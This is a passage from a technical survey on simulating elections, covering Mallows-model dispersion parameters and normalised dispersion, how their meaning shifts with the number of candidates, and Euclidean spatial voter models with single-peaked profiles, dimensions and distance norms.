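Elections with φ = 0.9 can have very different results from those under impartial culture, even though the row for φ = 0.9 looks much like impartial culture. The expected margin between adjacent candidates in the central ranking is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) of the electorate, or about 5% at φ = 0.9. In a large electorate, this is far larger than the random variation in the margin, so head-to-head votes almost always follow the central ranking and majority cycles almost never occur.

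In their guide to election experiments, Boehmer and colleagues report that researchers often try several evenly spaced values of φ (0.1, 0.2 and so on). Others use a single value, such as 0.5 or 0.8, or draw a new value at random for each election. A newer method is to set the normalised dispersion (norm-φ), which is the expected swap distance from the central ranking divided by its value under impartial culture.

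### Scales on which zero means disorder

Some papers write the same model with an exponential function, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−ρd). Caizergues and colleagues use this form and call ρ the concentration parameter. The conversion is ρ = −ln φ, so the scale runs in the opposite direction. On this scale zero means maximum disorder, and larger values mean more agreement:

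| | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All votes equal the central ranking | 0 | infinite |
| The worked example above | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Weak agreement | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Impartial culture | 1 | 0 |

The letter used for the parameter does not reliably indicate its scale. Lu and Boutilier call the exponential parameter λ. Marden writes exp(γd), where γ is negative whenever voters favour the central ranking, so the worked example has γ = −0.69. The most confusing version is exp(−φd), which Boehmer and colleagues mention in their guide, because it uses the usual letter with the opposite meaning. With three candidates, a value of 0.1 gives the central ranking a probability of 82% on the usual scale but only 19% in exp(−φd), close to the 17% of impartial culture.

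Software catches only some of these mistakes. prefsampling rejects any φ outside the range from 0 to 1, so a user who enters ρ = 2 gets an error, but a user who enters ρ = 0.1 gets nearly unanimous voters. In pref_voting, φ defaults to 1, so someone who selects the Mallows model and forgets to set φ simulates impartial culture. Researchers can prevent most confusion by printing the formula in their papers and stating which parameter value corresponds to impartial culture.

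### Several central rankings

Unless φ = 1, the central ranking in a Mallows model is the single most likely ranking, and its exact reverse is the least likely. The model is therefore a poor fit for an electorate with two opposed camps, in which a ranking and its reverse may both be common.

Suppose that half the voters come from a Mallows model with central ranking ABC and half from one with central ranking CBA, both with φ = 0.2. ABC and CBA then have a probability of 34% each, and the other four rankings have 8% each. If a researcher fits a single Mallows model to this electorate, the best fit is φ = 1, which is impartial culture. The best-fitting φ is the one that reproduces the average swap distance from the central ranking, and here that average is 1.5 for any central ranking, the same as under impartial culture. This is because every ranking is exactly as common as its reverse, and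 exactly one of the two disagrees with the central ranking on each of the three pairs of candidates, so their distances from it add up to 3. The result is the same for any value of φ that the two camps share.

The main feature of this electorate is that B is the second choice of 68% of voters but the favourite of only 16%. Treating it as impartial culture would hide this by giving B a third of the first places. In a large electorate of this kind, instant-runoff voting (IRV) would almost always eliminate B first, even though B ties with A and C in expected head-to-head votes.

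A mixture of Mallows models can represent such camps. Each component has its own central ranking, dispersion parameter and weight. For each voter, the program picks a component at random according to the weights, then draws a ranking from it by repeated insertion. The pref_voting documentation includes an example with four candidates and two groups with opposite central rankings. Both groups have φ = 0.5, and each voter is twice as likely to belong to the second group. The smaller group's central ranking then has a probability of 7.0%, compared with 13.7% for the larger group's and 4.2% for any ranking under impartial culture. A single Mallows model centred on the larger group would make the smaller group's central ranking the least likely of the 24 possible rankings.

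The components of a mixture can share the same central ranking. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (Collas and Irurozki, 2020) studies a population of experts and non-experts whose votes have the same central ranking but different dispersion. Unlike a single Mallows model, such a mixture can combine many nearly identical votes with a scattering of very different ones.

This flexibility requires more parameters: even two components need two central rankings, two values of φ and the weight of one group. Researchers can estimate these from real ballots, but the estimated groups mean little if a different set of parameters could produce the same distribution of rankings. Whether this could happen was unknown even for two components until *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2014) gave the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers the parameters. *Efficiently Learning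 Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) extended the result to any fixed number of components.

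## Why one Mallows dispersion value means different things for different numbers of candidates

A Mallows model with φ = 0.5 produces moderate disagreement when there are three candidates but near-unanimity when there are 100. The parameter φ sets how much each additional swap lowers a ranking's probability, regardless of how many swaps are possible. This matters for any study that varies the number of candidates or takes its φ value from a study with a different number.

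### The expected swap distance

The expected swap distance is the average number of candidate pairs that a voter orders differently from the central ranking. Repeated insertion, the method that builds a ranking one candidate at a time, leads to a formula for it, because each upward move of a new candidate adds one to the swap distance. For φ below 1, candidate number i moves up on average by

φ/(1 − φ) − iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ)

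places. Adding this up over all m candidates gives

expected swap distance = mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ), with the sum running from i = 1 to m

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy take this formula from earlier work by Persi Diaconis and Arun Ram. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the first candidate has nobody to pass, the second moves up 1/3 of a place on average, and the third moves up 4/7 of a place on average. The average total is 19/21, or about 0.90 swaps.

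Under impartial culture, a voter disagrees with any fixed ranking on half of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected swap distance is m(m − 1)/4. Dividing by this value shows how close a Mallows model is to complete disorder:

| Candidates | Expected swap distance at φ = 0.5 | Under impartial culture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 22.5 | 0.32 |
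| 20 | 17.26 | 95 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 97.26 | 2,475 | 0.04 |

The ratio falls because its numerator grows linearly with m, while its denominator grows quadratically. At φ = 0.5, a new candidate moves up by less than one place on average, however long the list is, whereas under impartial culture the hundredth candidate moves up by 49.5 places on average. For any fixed φ below 1, the ratio approaches zero as the number of candidates grows.

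### Normalised dispersion and how to convert it

*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) proposed using the ratio itself as the parameter, called the normalised dispersion or norm-φ. At 0, all votes equal the central ranking, and at 1, the model is impartial culture. At 0.5, a voter disagrees with the central ranking on a quarter of all pairs on average, whether there are five candidates or 100.

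The sampling procedure stays the same. The program first finds the φ that gives the chosen norm-φ for the given number of candidates, then draws rankings with that φ. There is no known closed formula for this conversion, but the ratio always increases with φ, so a binary search works:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 and calculate the ratio at its midpoint.
2. If the ratio is below the chosen norm-φ, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
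3. Repeat with the midpoint of the remaining range until it is narrow enough.

For ten candidates and norm-φ = 0.5, the search starts at φ = 0.5, where the ratio of 0.32 is too low. It then tries 0.75, where the ratio of 0.63 is too high, and 0.625, where the ratio is 0.46. After ten steps, the range around the answer of 0.653 is about 0.001 wide.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues list the φ required for several numbers of candidates. On the norm-φ scale, some of their values are:

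| norm-φ | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.209 | 0.345 | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.360 | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| 0.8 | 0.783 | 0.863 | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.982 |

Keeping norm-φ fixed therefore requires raising φ as the number of candidates, m, grows. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy proved that for large m the required φ is approximately 1 − h/m, where h depends only on norm-φ. For norm-φ = 0.5, h is about 5.7.

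The 2021 paper uses rel-φ, which is the expected swap distance divided by the total number of pairs. Impartial culture is therefore at 0.5 rather than 1, and norm-φ = 2 × rel-φ. The value that best fits a collection of political elections is 0.375 in that paper and 0.75 in *Map of Elections* (2024). A reader who enters 0.375 as norm-φ would simulate voters who disagree with the central ranking half as often as intended.

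For a fixed number of candidates, φ and norm-φ describe the same set of distributions. The choice between them matters when researchers compare different numbers of candidates or decide which parameter values to include.

### Two common assumptions about φ

Many experiments use the same φ for every number of candidates. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy suspect that researchers who do this assume the resulting profiles have similar structure. If structure means the share of candidate pairs on which voters disagree with the central ranking, the assumption is false even for small elections. At φ = 0.5, the expected share is 0.60 times its value under impartial culture with three candidates, but only 0.32 times with ten.

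Other experiments draw φ uniformly between 0 and 1, or use evenly spaced values, apparently to cover the range from unanimity to impartial culture evenly. Uniform draws nearly do this with five candidates, where about half of them give a norm-φ below 0.5, but that share rises to 65% with ten candidates and 95% with 100. Evenly spaced values have the same problem. With 100 candidates, φ = 0.9 corresponds to a norm-φ of only 0.31, so a study that uses φ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 leaves out more than two thirds of the range.

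*Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* states that the transition from agreement to disorder becomes more abrupt as the number of candidates grows. In their guide to election experiments, Boehmer and colleagues write that this justifies the high values of φ, such as 0.8, in some earlier studies, because with many candidates, lower values would have produced votes that were all fairly similar.

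These objections depend on measuring disagreement by the share of candidate pairs that are ranked differently. Someone who cares mainly about first places could reasonably argue that a fixed φ does keep elections similar as the number of candidates changes.

### What each version holds constant

The candidate at the top of the central ranking comes first on a ballot with probability (1 − φ)/(1 − φᵐ). This quickly approaches 1 − φ as m grows, so a fixed φ keeps the top candidate's share of first places almost constant. The same candidate's average position is

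1/(1 − φ) − mφᵐ/(1 − φᵐ)

which approaches 1/(1 − φ). At φ = 0.5 the average position is therefore about second place, both among ten candidates and among 100. Second place out of 100 is a much stronger result than second out of ten.

A fixed norm-φ instead keeps the top candidate's relative average position roughly constant. The table shows this position as a percentage of the way from first place to last, so it would be 50% under impartial culture.

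| Candidates | First places at φ = 0.5 | Relative position at φ = 0.5 | First places at norm-φ = 0.5 | Relative position at norm-φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 21% | 51% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 35% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

With φ fixed, adding candidates does not change the head-to-head probabilities between existing ones, but the top and bottom candidates of the central ranking are further apart when there are more candidates. At φ = 0.9, a voter ranks the top candidate above the bottom one with probability 66% among ten candidates and over 99.9% among 100. At norm-φ = 0.8, the probabilities are 72% and 77%.

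Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy proved that this conflict is general. They rescale each property so that its possible values run from 0 to 1. A parameter "covers" a property if, as the number of candidates grows, the property approaches a different limit for each fixed parameter value, and these limits fill the range from 0 to 1. It "cannot distinguish" the property if the limit is the same for all parameter values strictly between 0 and 1. For any property whose expected value always rises or always falls as φ increases, if norm-φ covers the property, φ cannot distinguish it, and if φ covers it, norm-φ cannot distinguish it.

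The proof relies on the fact that keeping norm-φ fixed at any value above zero requires φ to approach 1 as candidates are added. A model with φ fixed at 0.9 will therefore eventually show less disagreement than one with norm-φ fixed at 0.01. When φ is fixed, adding candidates moves any property that norm-φ covers towards its value under unanimity. When norm-φ is fixed instead, any property that φ covers moves towards its value under impartial culture, which is why the top candidate's share of first places shrinks towards zero in the table.

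In the paper's experiments, the properties covered by the theorem stayed roughly constant at realistic sizes, which the theorem doesn't guarantee because it only concerns limits. The paper also simulated how often the top candidate of the central ranking wins, with the number of voters held fixed. As candidates were added, this candidate's chances of being the plurality, Borda or Condorcet winner barely changed when φ was fixed, but all three fell when norm-φ was fixed. A study that plots how often this candidate wins against the number of candidates can therefore get a flat or falling line from the same voting rule, depending on which parameter it holds constant.

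Raising the number of candidates m with φ fixed adds candidates at the bottom of the central ranking, whereas raising it with norm-φ fixed is more like adding candidates of random quality. To test this interpretation, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy drew profiles of 100 rankings over 200 candidates, deleted random candidates until m remained, and compared the results with profiles drawn directly for m candidates. The plurality winner's score was nearly the same by both methods when norm-φ was fixed, but differed greatly when φ was fixed.

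### Measuring disagreement when the central ranking is unknown

Real data can show which version is more realistic, but real rankings have no known central ranking. The natural substitute is the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total swap distance to the votes. Finding it is computationally hard when there are many candidates, so researchers use an approximation based on the frequency matrix.

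A frequency matrix has a column for each candidate and a row for each position, and each entry is the share of voters who put that candidate in that position. The 21-voter profile for which four voting rules elect three different winners has this frequency matrix:

| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/21 | 7/21 | 6/21 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9/21 | 5/21 | 7/21 |
| 3 | 0 | 5/21 | 10/21 | 6/21 |
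| 4 | 13/21 | 0 | 0 | 8/21 |

The positionwise distance between two profiles compares their frequency matrices column by column. It measures the difference between two columns by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a share s by k positions takes s × k units of work. For example, moving a third of the votes from first place to second takes 1/3 of a unit, and moving them from first to fourth takes 1 unit. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) prefer this measure because first place is more like second place than like last.

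Candidates in different elections have no natural counterparts, so the calculation pairs them to minimize the total distance. A standard matching algorithm does this quickly without checking all m! pairings. The two profiles can have different numbers of voters but must have the same number of candidates.

To measure agreement within one profile, researchers calculate its positionwise distance from a unanimous profile, whose frequency matrix is the identity matrix. In the example, the best pairing puts B first, C second, D third and A last. Their average distances from those places are 19/21, 16/21, 15/21 and 24/21 positions respectively, for a total of 74/21, or 3.52. The distance between unanimity and a matrix in which all entries are equal is (m² − 1)/3, or 5 for four candidates, so the profile's distance as a share of this is 3.52/5 = 0.70. The Kemeny ranking gives a similar value of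 0.65, because its average swap distance from the votes is 41/21 and the impartial-culture value is 3.

The approximation loses information about which positions occur together on the same ballot. Szufa and colleagues give the example of three voters who rank the candidates ABCD, ACBD and DBCA. Their frequency matrix is the same as for ABCD, ABCD and DCBA, although only the second profile contains two identical votes. The measure can also understate disagreement between opposed camps. If half of the voters have one ranking and half have its reverse, the average swap distance from any ranking equals its impartial-culture value, but the normalised positionwise distance from unanimity is only about 0.75 when there are many candidates.

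### American football, Spotify and the Tour de France

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy tested the two versions on three collections of real rankings, chosen because the number of ranked items varies widely:

- In American college football, media outlets publish weekly rankings of the teams. Each week gives one profile for a single division, with 118 to 132 teams, and another for two divisions together, with 239 to 258 teams.
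- On Spotify, each profile covers one month in one country and contains one chart per day. Only songs that were on the chart every day remain, which leaves between about 50 and 160.
- In the Tour de France, each edition is a profile and each stage is a ranking of the cyclists. Only those who finished every stage remain, from about 20 to 140.

In all three collections, the normalised positionwise distance from unanimity stayed roughly constant as the number of items changed. In a Mallows model, this distance falls towards zero as the number of items grows if φ is fixed, but stays level if norm-φ is fixed.

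Estimates of φ from Spotify charts show this effect. The estimate is about 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for profiles with 160 songs. By the formula for the expected swap distance, both values correspond to a norm-φ of about 0.10 (taking 55 songs for the shorter charts), so the higher φ does not mean that longer charts change more from day to day. A researcher who used the estimate of 0.6 from the shorter charts to simulate 160 songs would get a norm-φ of 0.04, less than half the real level of disagreement.

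A fixed φ should preserve the plurality winner's share of first places and how often that winner is also the Condorcet winner, but both were lower in the football data when outlets ranked two divisions instead of one. The plurality winner's average share of first places was 59% in the single-division rankings and 49% in the longer ones, and the plurality winner was also the Condorcet winner in 91% of the shorter profiles and 72% of the longer ones. The longer lists come partly from different outlets, which could have explained the drop, but deleting the additional teams from these lists raised the figures to 63% and 91%. The plurality winner's relative average position, which a fixed norm-φ should preserve, was almost the same in the shorter and longer profiles.

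This evidence favours norm-φ, but none of the three collections is an election. All three plausibly have a true order of strength or popularity, which suits the Mallows model, and most of their profiles contain far more items than a political ballot. The test of first places and winners also used data from only one sport, football.

### How a comparison of algorithms can mislead

Busa-Fekete and colleagues, whose formula for head-to-head probabilities appears in the previous section, compared their algorithm for learning rankings with a simpler one at φ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With ten candidates, their algorithm was better at the lower values of φ. With 20 candidates it was also better at higher values, and they concluded that its advantage had grown. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy object that the same values of φ describe more similar votes when there are 20 candidates:

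| φ | norm-φ with 10 candidates | norm-φ with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Suppose that an algorithm beats its rival whenever norm-φ is below 0.4, regardless of the number of candidates. With ten candidates, it would win at the first three values of φ and lose at 0.7. With 20 candidates, it would win at all four, so it would seem to perform better in large elections even though it had not changed. The original conclusion may still be right, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of more candidates from the effect of more agreement. Repeating it at fixed values of norm-φ would help to separate them.

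Comparisons between surveys have the same problem. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and estimates φ as 0.5 for the first set and 0.9 for the second. On the normalised scale, these values are about 0.50 and 0.70, so the gap is about half as large. In a mixture of two Mallows models with random central rankings and a fixed φ, the two groups of voters become more clearly separated as candidates are added. A study of polarisation could mistake this result of fixing φ for an effect of the number of candidates.

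### When a fixed φ is the better choice

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy generally recommend norm-φ, but they also describe a situation that suits the original parameter, φ. When a website lengthens its list of the best smartphones, the phones it adds are probably worse than those already on it. Adding a fortieth phone should then hardly affect how often reviewers disagree about the top two, and a fixed φ has this property.

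Likewise, in elections, a fixed φ is more suitable if the additional candidates are fringe candidates whom almost everyone ranks near the bottom, whereas a fixed norm-φ is more suitable if they are as strong on average as the existing candidates. A researcher who has ballots from elections with different numbers of candidates can check which parameter varies less before choosing.

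## Euclidean models: voters and candidates as points in space

In a Euclidean model, voters and candidates are points on a line that runs from left to right, or in a space with a separate dimension for each political issue. A program draws a profile in three steps:

1. Draw a random point for each of the m candidates.
2. Draw a random point for each of the n voters.
3. Calculate the distance from each voter to each candidate, and list the candidates for each voter from nearest to farthest.

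Simulations usually draw all the points uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, the unit square or the unit cube. Of the 25 papers with Euclidean rankings in the survey by Boehmer and colleagues, 18 used two dimensions and 12 used one. A few used more, up to 20.

The idea comes from economics. In 1929 Harold Hotelling analysed where two competing shops would open along a street if customers went to the nearer one. Duncan Black (1948) applied similar reasoning to committees that vote on a quantity, and Anthony Downs (1957) to parties on a left-right scale. James Enelow and Melvin Hinich set out the theory for several issues in a 1984 textbook. Psychologists arrived at the same model separately. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) credit it to Clyde Coombs, who called it unfolding and used it to analyse how people rank objects.

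### Three candidates on a line

Suppose that voters are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with candidate A at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.6. A voter prefers A to B if they are to the left of the midpoint between the two, which is 0.35. The midpoint between A and C is 0.40, and between B and C it is 0.55. These three midpoints cut the line into four intervals, each with its own ranking:

| Voter's position | Ranking | Share of voters |
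|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | ABC | 35% |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | BAC | 5% |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | BCA | 15% |
| 0.55 to 1 | CBA | 45% |

The rankings ACB and CAB never occur because no voter ranks B last. B is between A and C, so a voter to the left of B is closer to B than to C, and a voter to the right is closer to B than to A. B beats A by 65% to 35% and C by 55% to 45%, although the fewest voters rank B first.

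B and C are only 0.1 apart, and 95% of voters rank them next to each other, compared with 67% under impartial culture. Voters in a Euclidean model therefore tend to rank similar candidates close together, a pattern that neither impartial culture nor the urn model can reproduce.

These percentages apply to one set of candidate positions. Most simulations draw new positions for each election, and the next draw may put A or C in the middle. If all the candidates' positions are independent draws from the same distribution, a single voter is equally likely to have any of the six rankings before the positions are drawn, as under impartial culture. Unlike under impartial culture, however, the votes within one election depend on each other. If one voter's ballot is ABC, the reverse CBA may be common, but ACB and CAB cannot both appear alongside them.

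### Why one dimension rules out majority cycles

A profile is single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered along a line so that each voter likes them less and less moving away from the voter's favourite in either direction. Elkind and her co-authors give the example of income tax, where a politician whose favourite rate is 20% is unlikely to prefer 70% to 40%. When voters and candidates are points on a line, the profile is always single-peaked, because candidates further from a voter's favourite in either direction are also further from the voter.

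Only the two candidates at the ends of the line can come last on a ballot, which gives a quick test of whether a real or simulated profile is single-peaked. In the 21-voter profile for which four rules elect three different winners, only A and D come last, so they would have to be at the ends. But the ballot ABCD rules out the order A, C, B, D, and the ballot ACBD rules out the order A, B, C, D, so the profile is not single-peaked.

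According to Black's median voter theorem, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner in any single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are sorted by their favourites from left to right. This voter and everyone after them in the order prefer the median voter's favourite to any rival on its left, and together they are more than half of the electorate. The same argument works for rivals to the right.

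The theorem also excludes cycles among the losing candidates. Removing the Condorcet winner from every ballot leaves a single-peaked profile, which has its own Condorcet winner. Repeating this step puts all the candidates in a single majority order. With an even number of voters, ties can prevent such an order. For example, if two voters rank the candidates BAC and two rank them CBA, A ties with C and C ties with B, although everyone prefers B to A.

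When the profile comes from positions on a line, the median voter's whole ranking is the majority ranking. For any two candidates, the median voter is on one side of their midpoint, and more than half of the voters are on that side too. In the example, the median voter, at 0.5, ranks the candidates BCA. The majority ranking is also BCA, since B beats both rivals and C beats A by 60% to 40%.

Not every single-peaked profile fits distances on a line. If only the order of the m candidates is fixed, 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings are single-peaked, because either end candidate can come last, then either end of the remaining line can come second to last, and so on. If the candidates' positions are also fixed, only m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings are possible, a count given in *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements*. Each pair of candidates has one midpoint, and a voter who moves past it swaps only that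 pair in their ranking. With ten candidates, the counts are 512 and 46.

The spacing of the candidates determines which rankings are missing. With four candidates in the order A, B, C, D, eight rankings are single-peaked but only seven can occur together. A voter who ranks them BCDA must be to the left of the midpoint between B and C and to the right of the midpoint between A and D. A voter who ranks them CBAD must be on the opposite side of both midpoints, so one of these rankings is always impossible. *Application of arrangement theory to unfolding models* (Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige, 2010) reports that, for a fixed order, different spacings can produce two different sets of rankings with four candidates, 12 with five and more than 2.2 billion with ten.

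Researchers can also draw single-peaked rankings without placing anyone on a line. Toby Walsh's method makes all 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings equally likely. With ten candidates, each end candidate is the favourite of one voter in 512 on average, while each of the two middle candidates is the favourite of about 25%. Vincent Conitzer's method draws the favourite uniformly, so each candidate has a 10% chance, and then fills each later place with the nearest unused candidate on the left or right, chosen by a coin flip. Boehmer and his co-authors found that Conitzer's method gives elections very similar to those with uniform positions on a line. They recommend using both methods because experiments often give different results under each.

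### How many rankings fit in more dimensions

In a plane, the perpendicular bisector of the line segment between A and B separates voters who prefer A from voters who prefer B. If three candidates form a triangle, the three bisectors meet at the point equally far from all three candidates and divide the plane into six regions, one for each ranking. One voter in each of the regions ABC, BCA and CAB is enough to create a majority cycle, so the median voter theorem does not extend to two dimensions.

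Four candidates have six bisectors. Six lines can cut a plane into as many as 22 regions, but only if no three of them meet at one point. Any three of the four candidates form a triangle whose bisectors meet at one point, which removes one region. There are four such triangles, so at most 18 regions remain, and no more than 18 of the 24 rankings can occur. For example, if D is inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, the six missing rankings are those that put D last, because one of the corners is always farther away.

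In 1977, the statistician I. J. Good and the economist Nicolaus Tideman published a general formula for the maximum number of different rankings voters can have. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022), in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms*, note that Bennett and Hays had found the same result in 1960. For m candidates in d dimensions, the maximum is the sum of the coefficients of the d + 1 highest powers of t in the expansion of t(t + 1)(t + 2)…(t + m − 1). For four candidates, the expansion is t⁴ + 6t³ + 11t² + 6t, so the maximum is 1 + 6 = 7 rankings on a line and 1 + 6 + 11 = 18 in a plane.

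| Candidates | Line | Plane | Three dimensions | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 11 | 46 | 96 | 120 |
| 10 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 | 3,628,800 |

With m − 1 dimensions, every ranking is possible, but some may be very rare because their regions are tiny or lie far from most voters.

### Relative dispersion

Relative dispersion is the spread of the candidates' positions divided by the spread of the voters' positions. In elsim, which measures both spreads by their standard deviations, a value of 0.5 means that candidates are half as spread out as voters.

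Its effect is easiest to calculate when both sets of positions follow normal distributions with the same centre. Let r be the relative dispersion, and measure positions along the line through two candidates. If the voters' standard deviation is 1, the standard deviation of the midpoint between the candidates is r/√2. Two voters disagree about the candidates only if the midpoint falls between them. Averaged over many elections, this gives

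probability that two voters agree on a pair = 1/2 + arcsin( r²/(2 + r²) )/π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Relative dispersion | Two voters agree on a pair |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 88% |

A larger relative dispersion therefore means more agreement, whereas a larger φ in the Mallows model means less. If the candidates are very far apart compared with the voters, almost all voters are on the same side of each midpoint, and the profile is nearly the unanimous one that the Mallows model produces at φ = 0.

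At the other end of the scale, where relative dispersion is close to zero, two voters agree on half of all pairs on average, as they do under impartial culture (φ = 1), but the rankings are distributed differently. On a line, all the midpoints between candidates are close to the centre of the electorate. Half of the voters rank the candidates from left to right and the other half from right to left, so any two voters agree on every pair or on none. In a plane, the voters surround a small cluster of candidates. With four candidates, six of the 18 regions have a finite area, by a formula that Kamiya and his co-authors also give. These regions shrink with the cluster until they contain hardly any voters, so about 12 rankings remain.

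Euclidean and Mallows models can differ even when voters agree equally on average. With three candidates, a Euclidean model with a relative dispersion of 1 gives an average swap distance of 1.18 between two voters, the same as a Mallows model with φ of about 0.44. Under that Mallows model, all six rankings have positive probability, and the expected margins are the same in every election with the same central ranking. When voters and candidates lie on a line, at most four rankings occur, and the margin between two candidates may be large in one election and almost zero in the next.

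### Number of dimensions and correlation between issues

A voter's preference between two candidates depends only on the voter's position along the line through them, so the formula for agreement on a pair does not include the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions does change how a voter's preferences on different pairs are related.

If four candidates stand on a line in the order A, B, C, D, a voter who prefers A to B is to the left of the midpoint between A and B, and so must also prefer C to D. In a Mallows model with the central ranking ABCD, a voter's order of A and B gives no information about their order of C and D. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) uses this contrast to argue for spatial models, since voters who share the same goals and differ only through independent errors of judgment would show no such correlation. The link between pairs weakens as dimensions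 are added, because A and B may differ on one issue and C and D on another.

The Euclidean model approaches impartial culture only if it has many dimensions and a relative dispersion close to zero. Adding dimensions is not enough on its own, because a candidate near the centre is still closer to most voters than one near the edge. With normal positions and a relative dispersion of 1, two voters agree on 61% of candidate pairs even in many dimensions.

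Correlation between issues has roughly the opposite effect to adding dimensions. If voters with left-wing views on taxes usually have left-wing views on immigration too, the electorate forms an elongated cloud. In elsim, a correlation of c between every pair of d issues gives a variance of 1 + (d − 1)c along the main axis of the cloud and 1 − c in every other direction. With two issues and c = 0.5, the variances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the cloud is about 1.7 times as long as it is wide. At c = 1 the cloud becomes a line, and profiles are single-peaked again. Merrill varied the correlation, the number of dimensions and the relative dispersion in his comparison of electoral systems.

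Giving voters and candidates the same correlation does not change the average agreement on a pair. A single number such as φ therefore cannot represent these settings. Two models can have the same average agreement on pairs even though one allows only 46 rankings of ten candidates and the other allows all 3.6 million.

### The shape of the electorate and the source of candidates

How voters are distributed can change the profile greatly even when the candidates' positions stay fixed. In the next table, A is at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.6 throughout. In the second row, voters follow a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the third, half are around 0.2 and half around 0.8, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1.

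| Voters' positions | ABC | BAC | BCA | CBA | B in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 35.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Normal | 22.7% | 8.2% | 29.0% | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Two groups | 46.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 49.7% | 3.6% |

The median voter is at 0.5 in all three cases, so the majority ranking is always BCA, but B's share of first places ranges from under 4% to 37%. A simulation that counts only Condorcet winners would give the same result for all three electorates, while one that uses a rule based on first places might not.

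When candidates lie on the edge of a circle and voters are spread uniformly around it, every head-to-head contest is a tie in expectation, as under impartial culture. This is because the perpendicular bisector between any two candidates passes through the circle's centre and splits the electorate in half. In a filled square, candidates near the centre have an advantage.

Researchers can also base the distribution of voters on a survey. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) discusses a one-dimensional model in which voters' positions in each American state come from the Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey.

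Simulations also differ in how they generate candidates. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* draws voters and candidates uniformly from the same cube, which makes the relative dispersion 1. A program can instead pick some of the voters to be candidates. Each candidate is then at distance zero from themselves and gets at least one first-place ranking, which can matter in a small election. Researchers can also draw voters and candidates from separate distributions, which lets them set the relative dispersion freely or place all the candidates to one side of the electorate.

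This choice matters most when voters form two groups. In the table's two-group electorate, only about 2% of voters are between 0.4 and 0.6, so a program that picks candidates from the voters would seldom produce a centrist like B. If the candidates came from the normal distribution in the second row, 38% would be in that range.

### Other ways to measure distance

Straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) suits a vote on where to build a school, but it is less obviously right for political issues. Elkind and colleagues suggest that a voter might add up the differences on each issue (the ℓ1 norm), or that a pessimistic voter might look only at the issue with the largest difference (the ℓ∞ norm).

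Suppose a voter differs from candidate P by 3 units on each of two issues, and from candidate Q by 5 units on one issue and not at all on the other. The straight-line distances are about 4.2 and 5, so the voter prefers P. Under ℓ1, which adds the differences, the distances are 6 and 5, so the voter prefers Q. If only the largest difference counts, the distances are 3 and 5, and the voter prefers P again. With only one issue, all three measures are the same.

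The distance measure also affects which profiles are possible. Escoffier and colleagues proved that four candidates in a plane allow up to 19 rankings under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, one more than under ordinary distance. However, under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, at most four different candidates in a plane can appear in last place across all ballots, a restriction that matters more when there are many candidates. Under ordinary distance, candidates placed around a circle can each come last for some voter.

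*Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites several works that consider ℓ1 distance more appropriate than Euclidean distance. Voting advice websites, which match users with parties, typically use ℓ1 when they ask about many issues. In simulations, however, ℓ1 distances depend on how researchers define the issues. Rotating all the positions leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change a voter's ranking under ℓ1. Some political scientists question whether voters' preferences in spatial models should depend on distance at all, and *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) describes a vigorous debate about this.

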